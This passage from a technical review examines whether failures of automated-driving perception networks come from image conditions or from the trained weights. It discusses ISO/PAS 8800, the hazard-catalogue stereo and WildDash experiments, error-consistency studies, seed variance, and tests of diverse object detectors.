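Burton urged in 2022 that the standards then in preparation refer to a causal model of safety. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, came out in December 2024. It proposes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies in AI systems and uses that model to derive safety requirements. One clause covers the cause-and-effect chain, and another covers classes of root cause.

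*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the central sentence of the chain, in which a triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency" and the resulting error can then spread through the AI system. The word "activates" implies that the weakness existed before the input arrived. The paper also reports that clause 13.3 requires safety analysts to identify the errors, the faults and the functional insufficiencies. A list of weather and lighting conditions would describe possible triggers but leave out most of what the clause requires.

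The word "fault" covers another group of failures. ISO's document addresses random hardware errors and systematic errors as well as insufficient outputs (ISO, 2024). If a memory error changes a weight while the car is moving, the network may misread an image that it handled correctly a minute earlier. In its worked example for traffic signs, BSI, the British standards body, considers only errors from functional insufficiencies because it assumes that other procedures handle hardware errors.

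Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "cause" strictly, requiring analysts to show what would happen if they intervened to change one factor. They acknowledge that other interpretations would demand less. Under their interpretation, a claim that fog caused a failure needs a comparison with the same scene without fog, and a claim that the training caused it needs a comparison with a differently trained network on the same image.

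### Recording only the image half

Engineers can still record only the image's part of a joint cause. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for listing triggering conditions, but also for linking them to insufficiencies. Burton counts coverage of all relevant equivalence classes as one kind of evidence a safety case can use. Limiting the vocabulary in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* to the sensor, content and temporal layers is practical because a simulator can reproduce a dirty lens or a billboard but not a gap in what a network has learned.

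A stronger argument for starting with images is that, as Sämann and colleagues point out, insufficiencies are hard to detect because they show only on particular data. Nobody had reason to suspect that network A relied on trouser legs until an image showed it. Engineers will often have to search with images before they can describe the network's half of the cause.

Even the part of the cause that lies in the image can be hard to identify after a failure. Priyadershi and colleagues altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, including fog, blur and changed brightness, so they knew which alteration was present in each case. They applied SHAP, a popular method that ranks factors by their contribution to a prediction. In cases they call silent failures, SHAP ranked the actual alteration among the top five factors only 52.9 per cent of the time. The statistical model behind the ranking accounted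 for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the car's planned path, so a better model might identify the alteration more often.

A record that names only the image condition becomes ambiguous when the network changes, because a triggering condition for one network, such as a floor-length coat, can be harmless for another. The next team can't tell whether the entry describes a current weakness or one that retraining has removed, and it has no warning that retraining may have introduced another. Recording the image condition, the network version and the result avoids this confusion and keeps the catalogue's advantages, but engineers must repeat the tests for every new set of weights.

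## Tests on images marked with catalogue hazards

A hazard catalogue is only useful if perception systems make more errors where its hazards appear. Zendel and colleagues tested this in 2015 by marking hazards in photographs and measuring how often stereo-matching algorithms made errors there. Zendel and others later marked road scenes and tested deep networks. Both series of experiments link hazards to errors, but the road-scene results also depend heavily on the network's training images.

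### Stereo matching in the marked areas

The team searched three public datasets for examples of the 289 catalogue entries they had judged relevant to stereo vision. They found 34 in Middlebury 2006 and 57 in Middlebury 2014, which both show indoor scenes, and 76 in KITTI, whose images were taken from a car on the road. These counts add up to 167, but some hazards may have appeared in more than one dataset, so at least 122 of the 289 appeared in none and went untested.

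The experts drew an outline around an example of each hazard they found. The team then compared error rates in four selections of pixels, called masks:

- "shape", the area inside the outline
- "box", a box of the same size with the same centre
- "random", a box of that size at a random place in the same image
- "all", the whole image apart from a strip at the left edge

The random boxes are a control. If small patches were harder in general, or if the experts had happened to pick difficult photographs, the random boxes would also have high error rates.

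A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity (its shift between the two camera images) was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm returned no value. The table shows the error rate in the shape mask divided by the rate in the whole image. The figures come from the expanded 2017 version of the study, which Zendel reprints and which differs slightly from the original.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI | z |
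|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Census | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 5.95 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 4.89 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.87 |

All six algorithms follow rules written by people, and none is a deep network. SAD, the simplest, adds up the brightness differences between two small windows and chooses the shift with the smallest sum.

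All 18 ratios are above 1, so every algorithm did worse in the marked areas of every dataset. The last column gives the result of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. For each image pair, the team subtracted the error rate under one mask from the rate under the other. They ranked the N non-zero differences by size, gave each rank the sign of its difference, and added up the signed ranks to get W. If the choice of mask made no difference, the positive and negative ranks would roughly cancel out, and

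z = W / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6)

would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time.

Five of the six algorithms exceed 1.96. The newest, cross-scale cost aggregation, reaches only 0.87, though hazards may still have affected it, since its ratios are also above 1. Its ratio is the highest of all the algorithms on Middlebury 2014 but the lowest on the other two datasets, so the effect of the marked hazards evidently varies with the algorithm even when no training is involved.

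When the team pooled all six algorithms, z was 9.64 for the marked areas against the whole image and −1.10 for the whole image against the random boxes. The 9.64 is probably too high, because six results on the same image are not independent. Still, the control worked as intended, since the random boxes were about as easy as whole images and the marked areas were harder.

Part of the effect may come from the scoring. SAD, census and SGBM, which have the three highest z values, ran with a filter that discards matches where the image has too little texture, and missing texture is one of the marked hazards. On a bare white wall, these algorithms may reasonably return no distance. The scoring counts this as an error, just like a wrong distance, although a distance reported as missing is better for a car than a false one.

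### What the unmarked areas contain

The stereo study supports the claim that hazards raise the error rate on average, but not the claim that an algorithm is safe where nobody has marked a hazard. If the marked areas cover a fraction a of the pixels and the error ratio is r, they contain a fraction a × r of all the errors. For example, if they cover 10 per cent of the pixels and the ratio is 2, they contain 20 per cent of the errors, and the other 80 per cent lie outside them.

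Some errors outside the marked areas may also come from hazards. The experts only had to mark each hazard once per dataset, because marking every occurrence would have taken too long. A second bare wall could therefore count as unmarked. This makes the measured contrast in error rates between marked and unmarked areas smaller than it should be, and it means nobody measured the error rate in areas free of hazards.

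The design can't separate the effects of individual hazards either. In Middlebury 2006, the team drew 55 outlines for 34 hazards, fewer than two per hazard, and averaged the errors over all of them. Some of the 34 could be harmless without much effect on the ratio. In KITTI, the laser scanner that measured the true distances also works poorly on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. True distances exist for 45.7 per cent of all pixels but only 37 per cent of those inside the outlines. The hardest pixels may well be among those without a true distance.

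### A follow-up with one learned algorithm

Zendel and colleagues mention nine algorithms in the abstract of their second stereo paper, also from 2017, but name only eight in the text. Of these, MC-CNN uses a neural network to compare patches of the two images, and the other seven are hand-designed.

This time the team sorted whole images into five groups by the share of pixels with a disparity error above four pixels. Images with a hazard were over-represented in the two hardest groups, where more than 20 per cent of the pixels were wrong. Zendel reports this trend for every dataset and algorithm, including MC-CNN. However, when several images showed the same hazard, the analysts had chosen the strongest example with the largest affected area, so the result applies to severe cases and may not hold for a little haze or a small reflection.

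The team tested MC-CNN with only one set of weights, trained on KITTI images. Testing a second MC-CNN with different training could have shown whether the same images stay difficult when the learned features change. The follow-up did not answer this question, but the team's next project included such a comparison.

### Marked road scenes for deep networks

In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel's team tested deep networks that label every pixel. They took single frames from dashcam videos filmed around the world and graded each frame "none", "low" or "high" for each of the ten hazard clusters: blur, covered road surfaces, lens distortion, the car's own bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air, interference from the windscreen, and unusual versions of familiar objects.

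The hidden test set contains 141 positive images, which show scenes within the networks' task, and 15 negative ones, such as an aquarium and a close-up of a white wall. A network can earn credit on a negative image by marking its output as invalid.

Each label is scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels the network correctly gives that label, divided by the number that have it in the annotation, the network's output, or both. If a car covers 100 pixels, and the network finds 80 of them but also labels 20 pixels of road as "car", the IoU is 80 / 120, or 67 per cent. The mean IoU is the average over all labels, so a rare label such as "bus" counts as much as "road", and a mean IoU of 30 per cent doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the pixels are wrong.

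To measure the effect of a hazard, the team compared the mean IoU of the images in the three grades. The WildDash website gives a formula that is equivalent to

loss = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low),

where each word stands for the mean IoU of the images with that grade. For overexposure, the best of the three networks in the paper scored 32.2 on images without the hazard, 23.5 at the low grade and 17.0 at the high grade. The loss is 1 − 17.0 / 32.2, or 0.47, so the network lost almost half its score. This was the largest loss of the ten. Underexposure followed with 0.34 and a visible bonnet with 0.32.

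Small losses mean much less, because the formula cannot give a negative loss even when a hazard helps. The smaller of "low" and "high" can never exceed the larger of "none" and "low", since both pairs include "low". Suppose a hazard has no effect and all three true scores are 30, but chance shifts each measured score by about two points. The average loss would then be about 0.07. Zendel lists losses of 0.03 for particles, 0.05 for occlusion, 0.08 for covered roads and 0.09 for unusual objects. Chance alone could produce losses of this size if the scores vary that much.

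For two of these hazards, the underlying scores even point the other way:

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Covered road | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |

Images with some occlusion scored higher than images with none, and the network did best on heavily covered roads. The images probably differ in other ways, since hiding part of a car is unlikely to make it easier to recognise. For the occlusion score, the team counted only people and vehicles and left out the largest of them. Images without occlusion may have fewer vehicles, or smaller ones in the distance, which are hard to outline accurately.

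The same difficulty affects hazards with large losses. Images with a prominent bonnet score a third lower, which is odd because a bonnet covers only the bottom of the picture. The network may mislabel the bonnet itself, or the cameras that show a lot of bonnet may also have poorer lenses or film different kinds of roads. The network scored 19.6 in tunnels and 31.3 in cities, which Zendel attributes to low light, uniform surfaces and the rarity of tunnels in the training data. If many of the underexposed images show tunnels, some of the loss blamed on darkness may come from a lack of training on tunnels.

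The published scores don't show how often the network fails when none of the ten hazards is present, because they don't include a group of images free of all ten. The team selected video clips because they contained a hazard, so an image graded "none" for overexposure may still be blurred or full of rain.

### Two networks that swap places

In the comparison most directly relevant to the dispute about catalogues, the team trained three networks with the same architecture on different sets of images. The first used the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, which come from Germany and Switzerland. The second used a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, whose street scenes come from around the world. The third used all 18,000 Mapillary training images. The table gives each network's mean IoU on three test sets.

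| Training images | Test on Cityscapes | Test on Mapillary | Test on WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Mapillary, similar number | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 |
| Mapillary, 18,000 | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

The Cityscapes network scores 19 points higher than the smaller Mapillary network on Cityscapes and 20 points lower on Mapillary. These gaps are probably far too large to come from differences in random starting weights, although the team seems to have trained each network only once.

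A fixed difficulty for each image cannot produce this swap. Suppose each image i has a difficulty dᵢ, each network has a general skill s, and the quality of the result is q(s, dᵢ), which rises with skill and falls with difficulty. The more skilled network then does at least as well on every image, and therefore on every set of images. The ranking can change only if some images are harder for one network and others are harder for the other.

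The two networks reverse in rank between Cityscapes and Mapillary. Light and weather are a less likely explanation than differences in streets, vehicles and cameras, few of which are visual hazards in the usual sense. Zendel describes the light and weather in Cityscapes as very uniform, and Mapillary as mostly daytime scenes in clear weather, so severe weather plays little part in either dataset. The ranks could still reverse if one network were better in glare, the other were better in rain, and the datasets contained different amounts of each, but the effect of a hazard would then depend on the network.

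Different labelling rules may account for some of the gap. Mapillary has a separate label for kerbs, while Cityscapes counts them as pavement or terrain, so a network that learned the Mapillary rules can recognise a kerb correctly and still lose points on Cityscapes. Manholes and cycle lanes cause similar conflicts. The team trained only on the labels that WildDash scores and did not merge any others into them, so training may have excluded some of Mapillary's finer categories.

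A few conflicting labels are unlikely to explain the whole swap. The Cityscapes score is a mean over 19 labels, so a 19-point gap in the mean is a gap of about 361 points in the sum. Three labels could contribute at most 300 points, and only if one network were perfect on them and the other got every pixel wrong. WildDash mostly follows the Cityscapes rules, which should have favoured the Cityscapes network, yet that network scored only 15.4 there against the other network's 27.4. In any case, an error that comes from learning a different labelling rule has no physical cause in the image either.

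Training also changed the results on the 15 negative images. The Cityscapes network scored 7.2, the smaller Mapillary network 12.9 and the larger one 27.4. The exact figures mean little with so few images, but all three networks were tested on the same ones.

### WildDash 2

The 2018 scores are too old to show how well current networks perform. Zendel (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, enlarged the dataset to 5,032 images with the same ten clusters of hazards. WildDash 2 has 776 hidden test images, including 144 negative ones. Developers can submit each algorithm to the WildDash website only three times, which makes it harder to tune a network to the test.

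The task in 2022 was panoptic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, such as two parked cars that overlap in the picture. A predicted region counts as a match if it has the right label and an IoU above 50 per cent with the annotated region. The panoptic quality, or PQ, is

PQ = (mean IoU of the matches) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN),

where TP is the number of matches, FP the number of predicted regions without a match, and FN the number of annotated regions that the network missed.

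The team first trained a network on Mapillary for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then trained it for another 50 epochs on a mixture of 3,618 WildDash 2 images and 3,618 Mapillary images. The extra training raised its PQ on the hidden WildDash 2 images from 37.6 to 42.2 per cent and lowered it on Mapillary from 35.1 to 34.1. It also changed the losses that Zendel reports for most hazards:

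| Hazard | Loss, Mapillary only | Loss after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Covered road | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Particles | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Windscreen | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Blur | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Overexposure | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Unusual objects | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Visible bonnet | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Occlusion | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Lens distortion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the same test images with the same hazard grades, the loss on covered roads fell by more than half after the extra training, but interference from the windscreen remained almost as harmful as before. The extra images came from the same collection as the test images, so the network may also have learned the annotators' habits. The 50 additional epochs might have helped by themselves. The paper doesn't include a control network trained for 50 more epochs on Mapillary alone, which would have separated these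 explanations.

This time the team also checked each hazard for statistical significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether images in one group tend to score lower than those in another. Seven of the ten hazards were significant at the usual 5 per cent level for the network trained only on Mapillary, but only four were after the extra training. A significant difference between two groups of images can still come from something other than the hazard, so Zendel is too generous in writing that the measured losses can be trusted when the test is significant.

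Severe examples of some hazards are also scarce. Only 1.9 per cent of WildDash 2 images, or about 96, have a high grade for particles. If the hidden test set has the same proportion, the loss for heavy rain, snow and fog is based on about 15 images. In 2018, the loss for particles was only 3 per cent, which Zendel attributed to one cluster mixing fog and heavy rain with slight snowfall. The images, networks and scores changed between the two studies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but "particles" evidently covers conditions of very different difficulty.

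The undated public ranking on the WildDash website lists three further results. Interference from the windscreen lowers all three networks' scores, by 39, 39 and 33 per cent. Two entries, whose names suggest the same architecture with different training data, have almost the same PQ on ordinary images (32.4 and 32.1 per cent), but one loses 22 per cent of its score to particles and the other 42 per cent. The third network has a lower PQ, 28.2 per cent, but the smallest loss for six of the ten hazards. A weak network can therefore have a small loss, because the formula compares each network only with its own performance on easier images.

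## Tests that show the same images to many networks

The two WildDash networks swapped ranks on average scores, which don't show which images each network got wrong. Researchers can find out by giving many networks the same images and recording every result separately. If image content alone decided the result, the networks would all fail on the same images. If only the weights mattered, two networks would share no more errors than chance predicts. Most experiments fall between these extremes, so it matters how many of a network's errors are on images that another network gets right.

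### A score for shared errors

Two networks that are right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. A κ of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means that the networks err on exactly the same images. Suppose networks A and B classify the same 100 images:

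| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 62 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 |

A is right on 80 of the 100 images and B on 70. Both are right on 62 and both are wrong on 12, so c_obs is 0.74. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so κ is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

With these accuracies, κ cannot exceed 0.74. It would reach 0.74 if A got right every image that B did, as one would expect if each image had a fixed difficulty and A were simply the better network. So a κ below 1 is not evidence against an image cause on its own. The eight images that only B, the weaker network, got right are better evidence against one, because they rule out a fixed order of difficulty, as the WildDash swap did.

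Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two networks are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. They also found problems with using κ for networks that rarely make mistakes. If only one network is perfect, κ is 0 however many mistakes the other makes, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined. Estimates of κ are also noisy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 images.

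### Always right, always wrong and disputed

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, applied this design to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They trained 13 variants of a standard classifier, ResNet-18. Most differed from the base network in one respect, such as the starting weights, the order of the training images, the optimiser or the number of training passes. One used a different architecture, DenseNet-121. They then tested all 13 on the same 50,000 images.

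They repeated the test with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a network that classifies images from small patches, and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. Here, they counted a result as unanimous if at least 10 of the 11 models agreed.

| Networks | Right for all | Wrong for all | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-18 variants | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
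| 11 very different models | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |

All 13 variants missed more than 7,000 of the same images. If all images had been equally hard and the errors independent, there would probably have been no image that every variant missed, and all 13 would have been right on about 0.8 per cent of the images. The error consistency between the base network and the variants was about 0.7, and a new architecture lowered it no more than a trivial change did. These results strongly support the view that the image determines whether a network fails.

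The same figures also show that the images alone do not determine every failure. On average, the 13 variants were wrong on 30.95 per cent of the images. Every variant missed the same 14.3 per cent, which accounts for about 46 per cent (14.3 / 30.95) of an average variant's errors. The other 54 per cent were on images that at least one variant got right. No description of those images could predict the result without some information about the network, because the same pixels produced both successes and failures.

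The 46 per cent depends on which networks were tested, and "wrong for all" means wrong for all of those networks. A fourteenth network could shrink the two unanimous groups but not enlarge them, and a much better one would probably shrink the always-wrong group considerably.

Meding and colleagues then removed the unanimous images and recalculated κ on the disputed ones. For many pairs of networks, κ fell close to zero. They conclude that the easy and impossible images had hidden differences between the networks. They argue that removing those images does not automatically lower κ, because two networks could still agree on the rest.

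They could, but the objection has some merit. Removing the images on which all the networks agree removes only agreements, which lowers κ. For example, two variants with an accuracy of 69.05 per cent and a κ of 0.7 disagree on about 13 per cent of all images. These all fall within the disputed 37.5 per cent, so the pair disagrees on 34 per cent of the disputed images, and the removal alone lowers κ to about 0.3. A pair with a κ of zero on the disputed images would have a κ of about 0.57 on the full set, which looks like substantial agreement. A fairly high κ can therefore come entirely from the unanimous images, even when the pair's errors on the rest are unrelated.

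### What the impossible images look like

People can usually tell images that every network gets right from images that every network gets wrong. Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of images, one from each group, and asked which image in each pair was easier for a network. The participants chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difficulty must therefore be correlated with something visible in the images.

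Meding and colleagues asked eight people to rate 300 pictures from the three groups to find out what set the groups apart. The networks' average accuracy was 64 per cent on pictures with a clear main category and 37 per cent on those without one. It was 61 per cent on pictures with a normal presentation and 34 per cent on those with a very odd one, such as a strange viewpoint or position. The number of categories in a picture had a correlation of −0.37 with accuracy, which accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation. The team concluded that no single factor explains the difference between the groups.

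A hazard catalogue can include odd viewpoints, but a sharp, well-lit photograph of a dog beside a bicycle contains no hazard in the usual sense. The photograph is hard to classify because ImageNet accepts only one label and the network has to guess which object the annotators chose. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that image content matters than to the claim that engineers can name the relevant content in advance.

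### Causes that the networks share

Ten networks can fail on the same image for a reason that lies outside the image. If they all learned from a dataset with hardly any long coats, for example, all ten may miss a pedestrian in a floor-length coat. κ would be high, but adding a few hundred pictures of long coats to the training set might fix the failure in all ten. The peculiarities of a single network can't explain a unanimous failure, but training data, labels or a training method that the networks share may explain it.

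Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, because different processes can produce identical outputs. For example, two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods.

In one condition, Meding and colleagues compared two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet and found that their errors were still highly consistent. This makes it unlikely that particular training photographs caused the shared errors. But both halves came from the same collection, with the same typical viewpoints and labelling rules, so anything missing from one half would usually be missing from the other.

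Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, instead varied the labels on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They used three sets of labels from human annotators who were right only about 82 per cent of the time. Networks trained on different annotators' labels still judged images more like one another than like people. This also held when the team randomly assigned the networks different architectures. Neither one annotator's mistakes nor one architecture can therefore explain the shared errors, but all the networks had learned from the same kind of tiny photograph.

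Labels can also make a task impossible for every network. One of the ten categories on which the base ResNet-18 did worst is "sunglass", which ImageNet separates from "sunglasses". No change of lighting would help a network choose between them. Meding and colleagues found that outright label errors accounted for only a minor part of the always-wrong group, but even when the label is correct, a second label may fit the image equally well and be marked wrong.

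The most telling control used images of pure random noise in 100 classes that differed only in how strongly the pixel values varied. The standard deviation was 1 grey level in class 1, 2 in class 2, and so on up to 100. Classes 1 and 2 are therefore easy to distinguish, while classes 99 and 100 are nearly identical. Networks trained on these images again agreed on which were easy and which were hard. The images involved no light source, medium, object or camera, so the difficulty came from how closely the task spaced its classes, not from any visual hazard.

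An early and much smaller study, Bennett and Min's *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020), tried to separate the kinds of cause directly. Bennett and Min trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that all of them confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks. Other confusions, such as ships taken for planes, varied from network to network, and Bennett and Min suspected that the background caused these. When they blacked out the influential background pixels in two ship images that one network had classified as planes, the network classified both correctly. Two images are too few to test this explanation, and the study's statistical comparison found no measurable difference between the two kinds of error.

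### Changing only the random seed

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 data 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, the order of the images and other chance elements of training.

Each test image had its own success rate. The networks got one image right in 36.2 per cent of the runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If two engineers each train one network by this method, using the same training data and architecture, there is a 46 per cent chance (2 × 0.362 × 0.638) that exactly one of the networks will get the first image right.

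Jordan's figures also allow an estimate of how many errors another seed would remove. Let εᵢ be the failure rate of image i. One network makes Σεᵢ errors on average, and two networks share Σεᵢ² of them. The average accuracy of 94.42 per cent means 558 errors on the 10,000 test images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance in accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images. Jordan calculated a standard deviation of 0.145 per cent from this formula, close to the measured 0.149, so the sum Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is about 210. Two networks therefore share about 558 − 210 = 348 errors, and each makes about 210 that the other avoids. In other words, about 38 per cent of a network's errors fall on images that a second run of the same training would get right. The corresponding κ is about 0.60.

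The independence that Jordan found is between a network's results on different images. The networks classified both pictures above correctly in 21.83 per cent of runs, and multiplying the pictures' separate success rates gives 21.97 per cent. Only five pairs in the test set departed from independence by more than 2 per cent. Knowing that a particular network failed on one picture therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of its result on another, if the second picture's failure rate is already known.

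Two images with the same hazard profile but intermediate failure rates and independent errors will often get different results, so one image can't reliably represent its class. This breaks the formal condition for a sufficient catalogue. But each image's failure rate is stable across thousands of runs, which is consistent with the weaker claim that a hazard only raises the rate.

Jordan's result holds for fully trained networks on test images that resemble the training images. It breaks down when the two differ, as when a network trained only on images of clear air is tested in fog. Networks trained from some seeds may then be better or worse in fog generally, so a network's result on one foggy image would help the tester predict its result on the next, but only for that set of weights.

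A network's results can change even without restarting its training. Meding and colleagues followed a single network through its 90 training passes. From one pass to the next, its decisions changed on an average of 6,184 of the 50,000 images, although its accuracy usually improved only slightly.

Networks trained with different random seeds can also have similar accuracy but very different robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For 100 images per network, they used a program that tries to prove that changing each pixel by up to a small fixed amount cannot change the network's answer. The ten accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but certified robustness, the share of images with such a proof, averaged 54.3 per cent with a standard deviation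 of 28.9 points.

Le and Cao divided the 100 images into halves. Seeds that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. All ten networks were tested on the same images, so the difference in this task lay in the networks. On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, and the correlation between halves dropped as low as 0.31. These were very small networks and images of 28 by 28 pixels. The program also stopped after five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't establish that a harmful change exists. Even so, an engineer who certified one digit network and shipped a retrained copy with the same accuracy could be shipping a much more fragile one.

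### Images that defeat networks and people

Comparisons with people help to show whether a network failed because the image was difficult or because its training had a gap, since people did not learn from the networks' dataset. An image that people can recognize, such as the blurred car, contains enough information, but one that people also fail to recognize probably does not.

Comparisons with ordinary viewers mostly suggest that the failures come from the networks rather than the images. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image classifiers on altered pictures, including line drawings and black silhouettes. The networks tended to get the same pictures wrong as one another, even more than people did. Between networks and people, the overlap in errors was close to what chance would produce (κ near zero) in two of the three experiments.

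Liu and colleagues found that people and networks both did worse on pictures that were harder for people, judged by how long people took or how much they disagreed. But when the team sorted the pictures by how many networks got them right, human accuracy hardly changed. People and networks evidently share some difficulties, and networks have others that people don't. Careless annotation may have exaggerated the difference, though, since the annotators were only 82 per cent accurate on ten everyday categories and were probably not trying very hard.

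The best recent evidence for an image cause comes from medicine. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five architectures to diagnose skin conditions from magnified photographs and tested them on images held back from training. Every network misdiagnosed the same 823 images. To estimate how many shared errors chance would produce, the team shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. Usually, between 0 and 3 images were missed by every network.

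The shuffling rules out coincidence, but the networks may all have failed because of the same gap in their training data. Cino and colleagues therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. The doctors' diagnoses matched the correct label for 29.6 per cent of the difficult images and 66.2 per cent of the others. The doctors also agreed less with one another on the difficult images. They reached a majority diagnosis on 14 of the difficult images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and that diagnosis was wrong for all 14.

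Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. The team could trace the labels of 254 difficult images from one source, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 245. A pathologist with a microscope had information that the photograph lacks. As with the overexposed lettering on the white van, the information is missing before any network receives the pixels.

But hardly any of these failures matched an entry on a hazard list. The doctors flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were among the 190 difficult images, they would account for less than 10 per cent of that group. The paper's abstract calls image quality "a primary driver" of the failures, while its conclusion says that quality explains them only partially and that the reason is still unknown. The numbers support the conclusion. Most of the difficult images were apparently clear and showed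 one disease that looked like another.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with current multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures and videos in words. Its 522 tasks ask, for instance, whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly. People could answer from the same material, so missing information can't explain most of the failures.

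The models nevertheless failed in similar ways. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers into 11 causes, such as misjudging a size or missing a decisive cue. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failing models did so for the same cause. This does not support the hazard list, because these causes are types of mistake rather than conditions in the image. Some of the agreement also comes from the questions, since anyone who wrongly answers whether a car fits into a gap has probably misjudged a size. The benchmark also excludes tasks that a closer look at the picture would settle, so it leaves out much of what fog and blur make difficult.

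In a further test on 388 of the tasks, four models could inspect the material repeatedly with software tools. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, and failures from a missed cue fell from 154 to 110. The scene and the weights were unchanged, so where the models stopped missing the cue, it had already been available, and the improvement came from how they examined the picture. Errors in judging depth hardly changed, going from 102 to 101. Probes of internal activity are another way to check whether a network has picked up information that it fails to use.

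### Object detectors on the same streets

In most of these experiments, each network gives one answer per image, whereas a driver-assistance system has to find every road user in view. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors object by object on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They calculated the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly and the share that all of them did. They also gave one detector, YOLOv8n, the views from five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre.

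| Set-up | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 92.2% | 72.9% |
| Five different detectors | 95.6% | 62.8% |
| YOLOv8n with five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |

All five detectors failed on only 4.4 per cent of the objects, while they disagreed on 32.8 per cent. Detectors from the same family also shared more errors. Adding YOLOv11n, a later member of YOLOv8n's family, corrected far fewer of YOLOv8n's errors than adding FCOS, which has a different design. If the images alone determined the errors, the overlap would not depend on how closely the detectors were related.

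In the last two rows, five networks on one view covered more errors than one network on five views. The comparison is somewhat biased against the five views, because Nagao and Machida scored the side views against the objects visible from the centre, some of which may not be visible from a shifted camera. The 95.6 per cent is also slightly inflated. If one detector draws a box around nothing, the measure counts an error for that detector and a correct result for the others, so stray boxes raise the disputed share even though no real object is involved.

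Networks disagree in the same way on real photographs. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) compared two versions of a detector on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. The version with the lower overall score found objects that the better one missed, as network B did in the example of 100 images. In a second experiment, they tested one detector on pictures with and without added random noise. Noise is on every hazard list, and it made the detector worse overall. But the detector also found some objects in the noisy pictures that it had missed in the clean ones, which the team had not expected.

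## Tests that change the image and watch for failure

Theodoridis and colleagues added noise to their pictures without changing the detector, whereas comparisons between networks use the same picture and change the network. With the weights fixed, any difference in the result must come from the change to the picture. Such a test can show that specific image content caused a failure, but only for the network tested.

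### Would the failure vanish?

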